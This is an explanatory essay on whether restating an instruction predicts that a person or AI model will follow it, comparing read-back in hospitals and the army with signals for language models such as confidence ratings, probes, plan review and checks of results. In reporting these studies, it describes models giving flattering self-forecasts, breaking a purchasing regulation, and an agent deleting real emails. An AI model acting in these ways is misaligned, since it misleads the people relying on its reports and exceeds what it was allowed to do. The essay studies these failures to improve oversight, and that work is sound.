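Hospitals use read-back when a laboratory phones a ward with an urgent result. In 2004 Barenfanger and colleagues reported in the *American Journal of Clinical Pathology* on 822 such calls, in which the laboratory asked the recipient to repeat the message. The repetitions revealed 29 errors, or 3.5% of calls, such as a wrong patient name or a wrong result.

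Aviation's incident files lack this kind of count, which records errors that read-back caught before they could do harm. Someone might have noticed a few of them later anyway, but a result attached to the wrong patient can look plausible, and repeating it takes only a few seconds. The count measures whether the message arrived intact, and a doctor who has received the right result can still give the wrong treatment.

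Read-back may also help the person who does it. Boyd and colleagues (2014) found that clinicians in simulated medical crises were more likely to know a piece of information if they had read it back. Part of this difference could come from attention, since clinicians who listen closely are more likely both to repeat something and to remember it. The study measured knowledge, so it doesn't show whether repeating an order makes people more likely to carry it out.

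Emergency teams use a spoken procedure called *closed-loop communication*. Fornander, Garrido Granhagen and colleagues (2024), in *The use of specific coordination behaviours to manage information processing*, describe its basic form: one person calls out a message, the receiver repeats its content, and the sender confirms the repetition is right. Answering just "yes" does not count as a read-back.

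They also allow for messages after the task is done, such as a nurse saying that the antibiotic has been given. This is closer to evidence of compliance than repeating the order, but it is still the nurse's own report, so a colleague who wanted to be certain would check the drip.

Although hospitals teach this procedure, teams often don't complete it. Härgestam and colleagues (2013) filmed 16 trauma teams in training and counted an average of 20 call-outs per team but only 2.8 closed loops. In real emergencies involving injured children, El-Shafy and colleagues (2018) found a closed loop for about a quarter of 387 spoken orders. Teams completed those orders sooner than the others, but the study was not randomized, and leaders may have closed the loop more often when the right person was already standing by.

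One obstacle to read-back is that many orders have no clear recipient. Fornander and colleagues transcribed videos of four real trauma cases and four simulated ones at a Swedish hospital. Team members addressed 77 of their 278 requests (28%) to the room in general in the real cases, and 67 of 190 (35%) in the simulations. When a doctor says, "Someone come here and give me a hand," nobody in particular has to repeat the request, and the doctor may not know whom to expect.

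Eight videos from one hospital can't show how common this is elsewhere. But together with the other two studies, they suggest that an organization can have a good written read-back procedure and still go without its protection most of the time.

### Confirmation briefs and backbriefs

A pilot's clearance usually leaves little to interpret, but military orders often leave subordinates to work out how to achieve a goal. Having them repeat an order therefore checks much less of what the commander needs to know. For this reason, the US Army distinguishes between two kinds of briefing.

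Subordinate leaders give a *confirmation brief* immediately after receiving an order, telling the commander what they understand their task and its purpose to be. In a *backbrief*, usually given after they have had time to plan, they explain how they intend to carry out the task.

Suppose a company has to block a road by dawn so that another unit can cross a river safely. In the confirmation brief, the company commander restates this order, which would expose a mistake about the road, the time or the purpose. In the backbrief, the company commander says that the company will leave at three o'clock and take the eastern track. The battalion commander knows that this track is flooded and can correct the plan. The confirmation brief could not have revealed this problem, because the company commander had understood the order.

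A backbrief describes what a company plans to do, and the company may still leave late or get lost. But the backbrief gives the battalion commander something specific to check, such as whether the company has left by three.

Neither briefing covers events that nobody foresaw. For those, US Army orders include the *commander's intent*, a short statement of what the operation is for and what the situation should look like at the end. It should let subordinates decide as the commander would want when the original plan no longer fits.

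In a study that Shattuck described in *Military Review* in 2000, company commanders from four US Army battalions received orders that included a statement of intent from their own battalion commanders. They then had to respond to developments that the orders did not cover. Their decisions matched what their battalion commander wanted in only 34% of cases.

The study was small and doesn't give a likelihood ratio for restating the intent. A decision that differed from the battalion commander's was also not necessarily bad, since there can be several sensible responses to a surprise. But the participants were professionals trying to follow the written intent of a commander they worked for, and they still chose differently about two-thirds of the time. So having the words of an intent is weak evidence that someone will apply it as its author would.

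A battalion commander can test this more directly by asking a company commander about a case the order doesn't cover, such as what the company will do if the enemy comes by a different road. The company commander can't answer by repeating the order, just as Davis and Wolf's patients couldn't count out a day's pills by reading the label aloud. The battalion commander also has to know what a good answer would be and listen for it, as a controller has to listen for the right flight level.

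## Other signals that predict whether a model will comply

In DriftBench, a correct restatement didn't help predict whether a proposal would follow its brief. How much that matters depends on what other signals the user has. Before a model starts work, the user can count the constraints, ask the model how likely it is to succeed, or check how it did on similar tasks. Researchers with the necessary access can also measure the model's internal workings.

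Researchers often compare such signals by their *AUROC*, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUROC is the chance that a signal scores a randomly chosen compliant run higher than a randomly chosen non-compliant run, counting a tie as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect signal gives 1. Every restatement in DriftBench passed, so every pair is a tie and correct restatement has an AUROC of 0.5. In the invented table of 1,000 runs, where models restated the instruction correctly before 99% of compliant runs and 95% of non-compliant runs, the AUROC is 0.52.

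### The number of constraints

Counting constraints takes no access to the model at all. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models short writing tasks with between 1 and 12 constraints, such as avoiding a letter or writing exactly three paragraphs. Programs checked all 36 types of constraint. When a task had *k* constraints, the average share of individual constraints that the models met was close to

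72.0% × 0.922^(*k* − 1)

Each added constraint cut the rate to about 92% of its previous value. Vasileva fitted the formula to tasks with up to eight constraints, and it predicted the rates for nine to twelve with an average error of 0.2 percentage points.

The chance of meeting every constraint fell much faster, from 70.7% for tasks with one constraint to 5.7% for tasks with eight. It dropped below 50% at seven constraints for GPT-5.5, at six for Claude Opus 4.7, and at three or fewer for 12 of the 15 models. In tasks with eight constraints, the models still met about 41% of the individual constraints.

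Failures on different constraints in the same response were nearly independent, so Vasileva treats the chance of meeting them all as roughly the product of the individual chances. Multiplying rates averaged across models gives too low a figure. Eight constraints at 41% each would give a success rate below 0.1%, but the average was 5.7%. The averages combine strong and weak models, and the strong ones probably account for most of the successes. A model's own rate is therefore a better basis for predicting its compliance.

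If half of the tasks had one constraint and half had eight, models with these average rates would comply 38% of the time. Learning that a task has only one constraint would raise the estimated chance of compliance to 71%, a likelihood ratio of about 3.9, and the number of constraints would predict compliance with an AUROC of 0.84. Most people's tasks vary less in their number of constraints, so the count would help them less.

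Some of the decline comes from limits on output length. When Vasileva raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's output limit, it dropped below 50% at five constraints instead of three. Telling models to plan before writing had no consistent effect on the three models tested, compared with a control that had the same output limit.

Xu and colleagues found that the share of format constraints models met barely changed as constraints were added. But Vasileva's later results, which cover up to twelve constraints at once, suggest that models may share some of the weakness Bhandari and Duncan found in people, whose accuracy on one rule drops when another is added.

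### Near misses and comprehension

Vasileva also measures a *comprehension-maintenance gap*, which is the average partial score minus the pass rate. Each checking program gives a response a pass or a fail, and also a partial score from 0 to 1. For example, a response of 48 words when the target was 50 fails but scores about 0.96. Despite its name, the gap doesn't compare restating an instruction with following it, since both numbers come from checking the response. For a constraint against repeating words, the average partial score was 78.6% and the pass rate 28.4%, a gap of about 50 points. For a constraint to include certain words, the gap was 2 points.

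Constraints with a large gap tended to lose more of their original pass rate as Vasileva added other constraints (the rank correlation between the gap and the trend in the pass rate was −0.58). The gap is therefore somewhat useful for predicting which constraints will fail first in a long list.

But the gap doesn't measure comprehension in a way that would help a user who asks for a restatement. Vasileva never asked the models to restate or explain a constraint, and inferred from the partial scores that they had understood it. Most words in a short text differ from one another anyway, so a model could score well on the repetition constraint without having read it. A response that has to include a word can hardly come close without including it, so the gap for that constraint would be small whether or not the model understood. A large gap means that models often nearly meet a constraint, which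 could happen whether they understood it perfectly or ignored it.

### The length of the conversation

Many constraints have to hold for a whole conversation. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in 1,400 simulated conversations of 50 turns each, with constraints taken from real chats. A judge model decided whether each reply met every constraint that applied at that point. In a separate check on replies written to meet or break a constraint, the judge was right 93.6% of the time.

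With one constraint from the first turn, average accuracy fell by 26% between the first reply and the last. It fell by 38% with three constraints from the start, and by 63% when the user added them one at a time. The 63% drop is partly due to the number of constraints, which rose from one to three during those conversations. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best model tested, accuracy fell by at most 12% with one constraint, 25% with three from the start and 40% when the user added them one at a time.

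When the user replaced a constraint with a new one, accuracy returned to about its first-turn level, even 40 turns into the conversation. So the number of turns since the user gave the constraint seems to predict compliance better than the length of the conversation does. Length may still matter somewhat, because accuracy often fell faster after a replacement than it had at the start.

A restatement might have helped predict compliance in some of these conversations. When a conversation outgrew a model's context, Canaverde and colleagues kept only the most recent part, which could have removed a constraint from the first turn. But they didn't ask for restatements, so we can't tell from their results how many failures restatements would have exposed.

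### The model's own forecast

A user could also ask the model to rate, from 0 to 9, how confident it is that it will follow an instruction. Researchers can instead ask the model whether a response follows the instruction and use the probability it assigns to the answer "true." With either method, they compare the scores with whether the model followed the instruction and calculate an AUROC.

Heo, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?*, asked models for such ratings after showing them a response, and the results were close to chance. They also found that the length and quality of a response could distort the test, since a model may rate a well-written answer highly even if it breaks a constraint.

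A confidence rating can forecast compliance only if the model gives it before answering. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had two small models rate their confidence from 0 to 9 before answering 1,200 prompts, half of which they then followed. The AUROCs were 0.55 and 0.52, so the ratings were about as uninformative as the restatements in the invented table.

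Larger models are slightly better at predicting a related outcome, whether a coding agent will succeed at a task. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents 100 difficult software tasks. A separate copy of each agent's model read the task and the existing code, without changing or running anything, and estimated the agent's chance of success. Other copies made their estimates after reading the finished code, either as ordinary reviewers or with instructions to look for bugs.

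| Model | Actual success | AUROC before the work | AUROC after, ordinary review | AUROC after, looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

These figures are imprecise because they come from only 100 tasks. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.2-Codex before it starts work runs from 0.50 to 0.75. The figures also concern whether the agent solved the task, not whether it followed its instructions.

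The forecasts were also much too high. Gemini 3 Pro's average forecast of its chance of success was 99% before the work and 77% after it. A user who knew the base rate could correct for this by lowering every forecast, but that wouldn't help distinguish successful runs from failed ones.

Overconfidence also appears in embodied agents, which act on physical surroundings. The eight models in *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) generally predicted near-complete success before they began and lowered their forecasts as they worked. Their judgments after finishing were more accurate but usually still too favorable. These agents could observe the results of their actions, whereas the reviewers in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment could read the new code but not test it, which may be why judging after the work was done helped the reviewers less.

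### Whether a forecast is about the model at all

When a model predicts its behavior correctly, it may only be repeating what it has learned about AI systems in general. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this with 12 models, counting versions with and without reasoning separately, on nine tests of behavior. One test measures how often a model abandons a correct answer in each academic subject when a user disputes it. The researchers asked the models to predict such rates and correlated the predictions with what the models did.

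| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Model's forecast about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Model's forecast about itself, with the exact test items | 0.24 |
| Model's forecast about "capable AI agents in general," with the same items | 0.28 |
| Measured behavior of other models | 0.53 |

Forecasts were no less accurate when the question didn't refer to the model itself, so the useful part of a self-forecast seems to be general knowledge about AI. Asking models about themselves mainly made their answers more flattering. For harmful behaviors, the models predicted rates about 15 points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Llama-3.3-70B forecast that it would never abandon a correct answer in any subject.

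None of the nine tests measured whether a model would keep to a word limit or a budget. The closest were two in which agents had to follow a policy while using tools. On those two, other models' behavior poorly predicted how a model would behave, with correlations of −0.09 and 0.38. The models' forecasts about themselves were also weak, at 0.11 and 0.22, even when they were shown the test items. They saw only the start of each task, so part of the difficulty was predicting a long interaction.

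These results give a user little reason to trust a model's statement that it is confident it can do a task. They also suggest that when a user has no track record for a model, the behavior of other models on the same task is often a better predictor.

### Signals inside the model

A *linear probe* looks for signs of future compliance in a model's internal state. Unlike a restatement probe, it doesn't ask the model anything. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, *h*. Researchers record this list at a fixed point, such as the last token of the prompt, for many prompts whose outcome they know. They then choose a list of weights, *w*, and a constant, *b*, so that

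*w* · *h* + *b*

is high for prompts that the model went on to follow and low for the rest. With those weights, they can score a new prompt before the model has written anything.

In *Do LLMs "Know" Internally When They Follow Instructions?* (Heo, Heinze-Deml et al., 2024), a probe for instruction-following reached AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.88 on unseen tasks when the types of instruction were familiar, but was close to chance on new types. Its signal was more closely related to how a prompt was phrased than to how difficult the instruction was. If this holds generally, a model could restate two wordings of a request equally well yet have quite different chances of following them.

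Dong and colleagues used the same 1,200 prompts to compare a linear probe with the confidence rating and with perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts the text of the prompt.

| Signal before the response | AUROC, Qwen3-8B | AUROC, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Perplexity of the prompt | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Linear probe | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The probe predicted compliance far better than asking the model did. Its scores are probably slightly too high, because the researchers reported the layer that performed best on the same prompts. The probe may also have learned something simple, such as that this model usually fails word limits. A list of pass rates for each type of constraint could have supplied the same information without any access to the model, but the researchers didn't compare the probe with one. A probe that had learned such a list would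 fail on new types of instruction, as Heo and colleagues' probe did.

In a later study, *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026) dispute that probes can predict compliance before the model starts writing. They trained probes on nine tasks with three small models. Accuracy was near the 50% expected from guessing before the response began, and rose to between 85% and 95% during it. Probes trained on one task often did poorly on others, and a single probe for all nine did worse than the task-specific probes, so the researchers argue that models have no general internal signal of compliance.

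The evidence against a general signal fits the earlier failure on new types of instruction. The finding about timing is less convincing, because some of the responses seem to have come from existing collections of text. A model's state beforehand could not show whether a response it didn't write would comply. A probe that works only once the response is under way is also less useful to a user, who could by then check the text, though it could help software stop a long run early.

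Linear probes need access to a model's internal state. For commercial models, usually only the developer has that access.

### Repeated and reworded trials

A model's past rate of following an instruction is the most direct evidence of how often the model will follow it again. Results on the same prompt are also quite consistent. Vasileva had three models try each task five times and counted a success if any attempt met every constraint. Nearly all the responses were different, but the extra attempts raised the success rate only about two-fifths as much as independent attempts would have, because the models tended to fail the same prompts repeatedly.

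A small change to the prompt can alter whether a model complies. Dong and colleagues took the 541 prompts of IFEval and wrote nine variants of each. Three reworded the request, three added a harmless extra constraint, and three changed the task or a value such as the word count. GPT-5 followed 95.9% of the original prompts, but it followed all ten versions of only 78.4%. The corresponding figures were 92.1% and 71.0% for Llama-3.3-70B, and 61.6% and 27.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

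Even so, success on one version helps considerably in predicting success on the others. If GPT-5 had followed each version independently 95.9% of the time, it would have passed all ten in only about 66% of the sets. It did better than that because its failures were concentrated in certain sets, which makes past trials useful.

Of the changes tested, rewording the instruction reduced compliance the least. GPT-5 followed the original and all three rewordings in 90.4% of sets, and the original and all three versions with an extra constraint in 86.5%. In a pilot with Qwen3-8B, changing "at most 600" words to "at most 610" made many responses fail. Trial runs should therefore use the same limits as the real task.

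Suppose the landlord manages many buildings, sends water notices often and wants to estimate the model's compliance rate to within ten percentage points. If the true rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the number needed for 95% confidence is about

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / 0.10²

| True compliance rate | Trial runs needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 97 |
| 80% | 62 |
| 90% | 35 |

The landlord doesn't know the true rate in advance, so the safe choice is 97 runs. Even if the model complies in ten runs out of ten, the true rate could be as low as 74% at the same level of confidence.

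The runs also have to resemble the future tasks. If the landlord tries ten versions of the notice seven times each, and the model either always or never complies on a given version, the 70 runs provide only as much information as ten independent runs. At a true rate of 80%, the margin of error would then be about 25 points instead of 9.

Running trials is too much work for a single notice, when it is easier to count the words. Trials make sense for an instruction that someone will use hundreds of times. They estimate how often the model follows that instruction, but can't show which of the next hundred notices will be too long.

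### No comparison on the same runs

No study seems to have used the same runs to compare restatement with confidence ratings, linear probes or repeated trials. Dong and colleagues came closest by measuring three signals for the same prompts, but restatement was not one of them. In the DriftBench data, the choice of model and the type of conversation both predicted compliance much better than restatement did.

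Comparing AUROCs from different studies is risky because the tasks and models differ, and a set of very easy and very hard prompts can make almost any signal look good. Even in a fair comparison, the ceiling effect limits how well restatement could predict compliance. If models restate 99% of instructions correctly and comply with 80%, the AUROC of restatement can't exceed 0.525, even if every wrong restatement comes before a failure. Getting near the linear probes' 0.76 would require asking the model a harder question. Researchers could test this with an open model by recording its answer to that question, its confidence and its internal state before each run.

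## What each kind of confirmation step verifies

A *confirmation step* is anything a user asks of a model before or during the work to check that the model will do it as intended. Restatement is the most familiar kind. The user can also ask how the model would handle an awkward case, review its plan, or have software display the settings about to take effect.

The more closely a confirmation step's answer depends on what controls the action, the better evidence it is of what the agent will do. Suppose a landlord tells an agent to email a notice to all tenants on Tuesday at nine, and the agent enters Thursday in the mail program by mistake. If the landlord asks the agent to confirm the time, it can copy "Tuesday at nine" from the landlord's message without checking the mail program. But if the mail program displays the time it has saved, the landlord will see "Thursday," because the display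 comes from the setting that determines when the email is sent.

So it helps to ask whether a step's result would change if the model were about to do the work wrong. The table ranks the main steps roughly by that standard, from weakest to strongest. The last row is a check after the work, which confirms nothing in advance but is the alternative that the other steps need to improve on.

| Step | What it catches | What it misses | Who has to notice the error |
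|---|---|---|---|
| A bare "understood" | A message that never arrived | Everything else | The user, who has nothing to compare |
| Verbatim repetition | Missing or garbled text | Misreadings and failures to comply | The user |
| Paraphrase | Misreadings, ambiguous wording, the user's own slips | Lack of skill, competing aims | The user |
| Answers about edge cases | Misreadings that matter only in unusual cases | Cases nobody asked about, failures to comply | The user, who must know the right answer |
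| Plan | A bad method, a missing step | Departures from the plan, poor execution | The user |
| Small worked sample | Lack of skill, habits that override the instruction | Rare cases, problems that arise only in long work | The user or a checking program |
| Read-back generated from what will run | A command, query or setting that differs from the request | Bad data, failures while it runs | The user or a second model |
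| Check during the work | Violations as they happen | Constraints that apply only to the finished whole | The user, a program or a second model |
| Check of the result or log | Violations in the finished work or in how the agent did it | Harm that nobody can undo | The user, a program or a second model |

The last column can change the ranking, because even an exact display of the saved time is useless if the landlord clicks "OK" without reading it.

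### Paraphrases and questions

A paraphrase is most useful when the instruction is ambiguous or wrong. A landlord's message that "the water will be off for a day" could mean 24 hours or only working hours. The paraphrase "no water from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m." shows the landlord how the model interpreted it. The landlord may also notice a wrong date in the paraphrase that they overlooked in their own message, much as air traffic controllers sometimes realize they misspoke when they hear a pilot read back an instruction.

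A model can ask a clarifying question about a gap in the instruction instead of guessing. In *ClarEval* (2026), GPT-4o, a model from 2024, solved 89.0% of programming tasks when it had the missing details and 8.9% when it had only vague instructions. The difference is closer to an upper limit on the benefit of asking than to a typical benefit, because the clarified version supplied exactly the right details and ordinary requests may leave out much less.

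The benefit of clarification also depends on what is missing. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimated that clarification would raise agents' success by about 15 percentage points when the goal was unclear, 8 points when the background information was unclear, and only 3 points when the constraints were. Compliance with constraints was still just 30.1%, so agents often broke them even after being told about them.

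A useful question must also be one the user can answer, as *Asking What Matters* (2026) emphasizes in a study of software tasks. The landlord can tell the agent when the water will go off, but probably not which mail protocol to use.

The user can also question the model about cases that the instruction doesn't spell out. If the landlord asks whether the phone number counts towards the 120 words, the model can't answer by copying the instruction. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used questions like this to test models' understanding separately from their work. Nine models were each given 100 software projects based on real freelance commissions, and questioned a simulated client before starting. One copy of the model then built the software, while another answered about five questions on what the client wanted. For a booking system, one question might be which cancellations qualify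 for a refund.

GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% on the questions, and its software passed every test in 67% of the projects. Unlike the restatements in DriftBench, these answers were wrong often enough that an error could serve as a warning. Across the nine models, the two scores had a correlation of 0.89, so models that understood clients better also tended to deliver more working software. But stronger models may simply be better at both, and a correlation between models can't show whether a particular model failed on the projects it had misunderstood.

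### Plans and samples

A plan shows the user how the agent intends to do the work, so, like a military backbrief, it can reveal a bad method in time to change it. *Waypoint* (2026) gives coding agents rules for writing plans that developers can check. While planning, the agent can inspect the project but may write only the plan. It must state its hidden assumptions and define completion with yes-or-no criteria. Each criterion needs either a command to run and its expected result, or a note that a person must judge it. After approving the plan, the developer can use these criteria to check the finished work.

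People seem to review plans more carefully than single actions. Users of the coding agent Claude Code reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its requests to take a particular action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Some users may reject a plan just because they changed their minds, so the 39% figure doesn't measure how many faulty plans they catch.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) tested that directly. Its 248 participants reviewed an AI assistant's plans for six everyday tasks, such as making payments and arranging travel. Three plans were correct and three were flawed. In the two groups that could not edit the plans, participants trusted about 87% of the correct plans and about 87% of the flawed ones. Their approval therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1, just like a correct restatement in DriftBench.

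Some of that trust was reasonable, since one flawed plan still led to the right result about three-quarters of the time. But another flawed plan never worked in these groups. It put two transactions into a single step, and the agent carried out only one of them. At least 80% of people still trusted it. Letting people edit the plans slightly improved that plan but made all three correct plans worse on average.

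*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), a preliminary study, found signs that asking a model to refine its plan can raise people's trust without helping them judge whether the plan is right.

A small worked sample is a harder test than a plan because the model has to do some of the work. A landlord who needs notices for 40 buildings, each within a word limit, can ask for three and count the words. This would reveal a model that can't keep to the limit or tends to ignore it. A sample can still miss problems that arise only at full scale. Summer Yue's agent behaved well on a small test inbox before it deleted emails from the real one.

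### Translating a query back into plain language

Databases provide the best-studied example of a read-back generated from the command that will run. A user asks a question in plain language, and a model turns it into a query, a precise command in a language such as SQL. The model may misread the question, so the user has to check the query. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025) notes that this is true even for people who know SQL. For people who don't know SQL, software can translate the query back into plain language.

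*Explaining Queries over Web Tables to Non-Experts* (2018) describes a program that used fixed rules to put queries into words. Each operation in the query language had its own phrase, and the program combined the phrases to match the structure of the query. One user wanted to know the last year a team had played in a certain league. The program described the correct query as finding the highest year among the rows for that league. It described a wrong query as finding the lowest year among the rows with the highest value in a column about a cup competition. Both queries returned the right answer, 2004, so a user who checked only the result could have accepted either one.

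In that study, 35 people without special training saw explanations of seven candidate queries for each question, with the relevant table cells highlighted. They picked a correct query, or recognized that there wasn't one, 78.4% of the time. People who saw only the formal queries could not identify the correct ones. The list included a correct query for 56% of questions. People chose a correct query for 44.6% of questions, while the software's first choice was correct for 37.1%.

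A program that translates a query by fixed rules is given only the query, so the user's request can't influence the translation. This is an advantage over a model's explanation, because a model given both the request and the query might describe the query the user wanted instead of the one it wrote.

Users of *SQLucid* (2024) can correct the explanation as well as read it. In one example, the software takes "the first quarter" to mean January. The user sees the mistake in the explanation, changes it to January through March and gets a new query. Thirty people tried SQLucid and two other tools, with eight tasks and ten minutes for each tool. Of the tasks they completed, they got 85% right with SQLucid, compared with 67% and 56% with the other two.

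The paper describes this as an improvement from 48%, the share of tasks where SQLucid's first query was correct, to 85%. But the 85% leaves out tasks that people skipped or didn't reach. If those count as failures, people got about 70% right, which is still a large improvement. With DIY, the better of the other two tools, they got only about 43% right, slightly below the 48% of DIY's first queries that were correct.

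Ning, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors*, found no clear benefit from similar tools. They asked 26 people to repair incorrect queries. People fixed 55% without help and 53% to 60% with step-by-step explanations, diagrams or a chatbot, but these differences could easily be due to chance. Because every query was wrong, the study couldn't measure how often people approve a bad one. Most participants found the step-by-step explanations effective for spotting errors, but half did not find them useful for repairs. SQLucid may have done better because its users could repair a query by editing the explanation.

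An accurate read-back can also look right when the query will fail. In one SQLucid test, a query searched for people whose citizenship was "French," but the database listed them under "France." An accurate read-back of that query would match the request, so the user would have to look at the data or the result to find the problem.

Software can also compare the query with the question. *TraceSQL* (2026) breaks a question into separate requirements, explains what the query does and checks whether the explanation matches the requirements. The model can instead write the query several times to see whether the versions agree. *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (2026) found that comparing the query with the question worked better than checking for agreement. Agreement was least informative on simple queries, where the model often made the same mistake every time.

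### Approving actions during the work

Before a coding agent runs a command, its software can show the user the exact command and ask for permission. This read-back is more direct than any paraphrase, because the displayed text is what will run.

Yet people often approve dangerous commands. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to run commands. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. The software replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and the testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. They rejected about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and the testers caught only six that it missed.

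Anthropic has an interest in this result because it was introducing the automated check to replace the requests. The testers also worked in a practice environment, where they had less to lose than on their own projects. But *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found similar habits in a survey of 203 working developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security incidents or other worrying practices approved actions this way more often than those who didn't.

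Supervision during the work can still help. In one of the *Plan-Then-Execute* tasks, the plan was correct but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. The result was correct in 3% to 6% of cases when the agent worked alone and in 22% to 23% when people could intervene as it worked.

### Checking and repairing the result

After the work is done, the user can inspect the result or the log instead of predicting whether the model will comply. The check is still only as reliable as whoever makes it, and finding a violation doesn't guarantee that it will be fixed. In DriftBench, four models received warnings that named the broken constraint, and the warnings clearly helped only one of them.

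Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, had models repair their own responses. In the simplest version, a model judged which constraints its response broke and then rewrote it. In the most effective version, the model wrote five new responses and then judged which was best. With ten constraints per task, this raised the share of constraints that Llama-3.3-70B met from 66% to 70%. As a judge, the model was right about only 73% of constraints. When the researchers instead used programs that checked each constraint exactly, the share met rose to 75%.

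Repair therefore removed about an eighth of the violations when the model was the judge and a quarter when the judge was perfect. In 7 of the 538 tasks with ten constraints, however, the new response no longer addressed the user's question. Explaining the violations to the model before it rewrote the response slightly reduced the benefit. Llama-3.3-70B dates from 2024, and newer models may well be better at both judging and repairing.

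Users often just ask a model to double-check its answer. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested this with 12 models acting as a company's purchasing assistant. The prompt mentioned a regulation on purchases over $1,000 from suppliers without an environmental certificate, and certified suppliers cost nearly twice as much. After the assistant recommended a supplier, the user asked, "can you double-check that?"

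Most models kept at least 80% of their compliant recommendations, but GLM 4.7 kept 71% in one condition and 83% in another. Models varied more in how often they corrected violations. Kimi K2.5 corrected 62%, while Grok 4.1, Nemotron 3 and MiniMax M2.7 corrected none.

Double-checking raises compliance only if it fixes more bad answers than it spoils good ones. When the prompt mentioned no fine, MiniMax M2.7 complied in 77% of its first answers. When asked to double-check, it kept 87% of those and corrected none of the others, so double-checking every answer would lower its compliance to about 67%. With a small fine, Llama 4's compliance would fall from 68% to about 62%. GLM 4.7 abandoned more of its good answers but also corrected more of its bad ones, so with a medium fine its compliance would rise from 48% to about 56%.

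These estimates are rough because each condition had at most 25 runs. The prompt also presented the regulation as information, not as an order to comply, so not every violation was plain disobedience. Still, a user can't assume that asking a model to double-check is harmless.

Naming the rule worked much better. When the user pointed out that the regulation required a certified supplier and asked for a new recommendation, models corrected 67% to 100% of their violations. But the user has to notice the violation first, so this step doesn't help detect violations.

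### How many failures each check prevents

In an invented example, a model does 1,000 tasks and fails 150. It misunderstands 30 of them and fails them all. It understands the other 970 but doesn't follow the instruction in 120 of them, or about 12%. If the user checks a paraphrase before each task and corrects 27 of the 30 misunderstandings, the model still fails about 3 of those 27 tasks, assuming the same 12% rate. With the 3 misunderstandings the user missed and the original 120 failures, total failures fall from 150 to about 126.

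If the user instead checks every result, and catches and repairs 80% of the failures, 30 remain.

The answer changes if misunderstanding causes most of the failures. Suppose the model misunderstands 120 tasks and fails 30 of the 880 it understands. An equally good paraphrase check corrects 108 of the 120 misunderstandings, leaving only about 46 failures.

| Check | Failures left when 30 tasks are misunderstood and 120 not followed | Failures left when 120 tasks are misunderstood and 30 not followed |
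|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 150 |
| Paraphrase | 126 | 46 |
| Result, by the user | 30 | 30 |
| Result, by a model with the same misunderstanding | 54 | 126 |
| Paraphrase, then result by the user | 25 | 9 |
| Paraphrase, then result by a model with the same misunderstanding | 28 | 19 |

The fourth row shows the risk of letting a model check its own work. A model that took "a day" to mean 24 hours will check the notice against the same reading. The example assumes that the model fixes 80% of its other failures but none of its misunderstandings. A paraphrase check is most valuable when the user won't look at the result, because it corrects mistakes the model can't find on its own.

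The 80% repair rate is optimistic for a result check done by software. In the test by Elder and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B removed only about 12% of its violations when it acted as its own judge. To match the paraphrase check, a result check has to repair about 16% of the failures when 30 tasks are misunderstood, and about 70% when 120 are.

The first set of numbers probably applies more to clear requests like the landlord's, since models seldom misread a word limit. The second applies more to requests such as "write something to the tenants about the water," where the model has to guess the date, length and tone.
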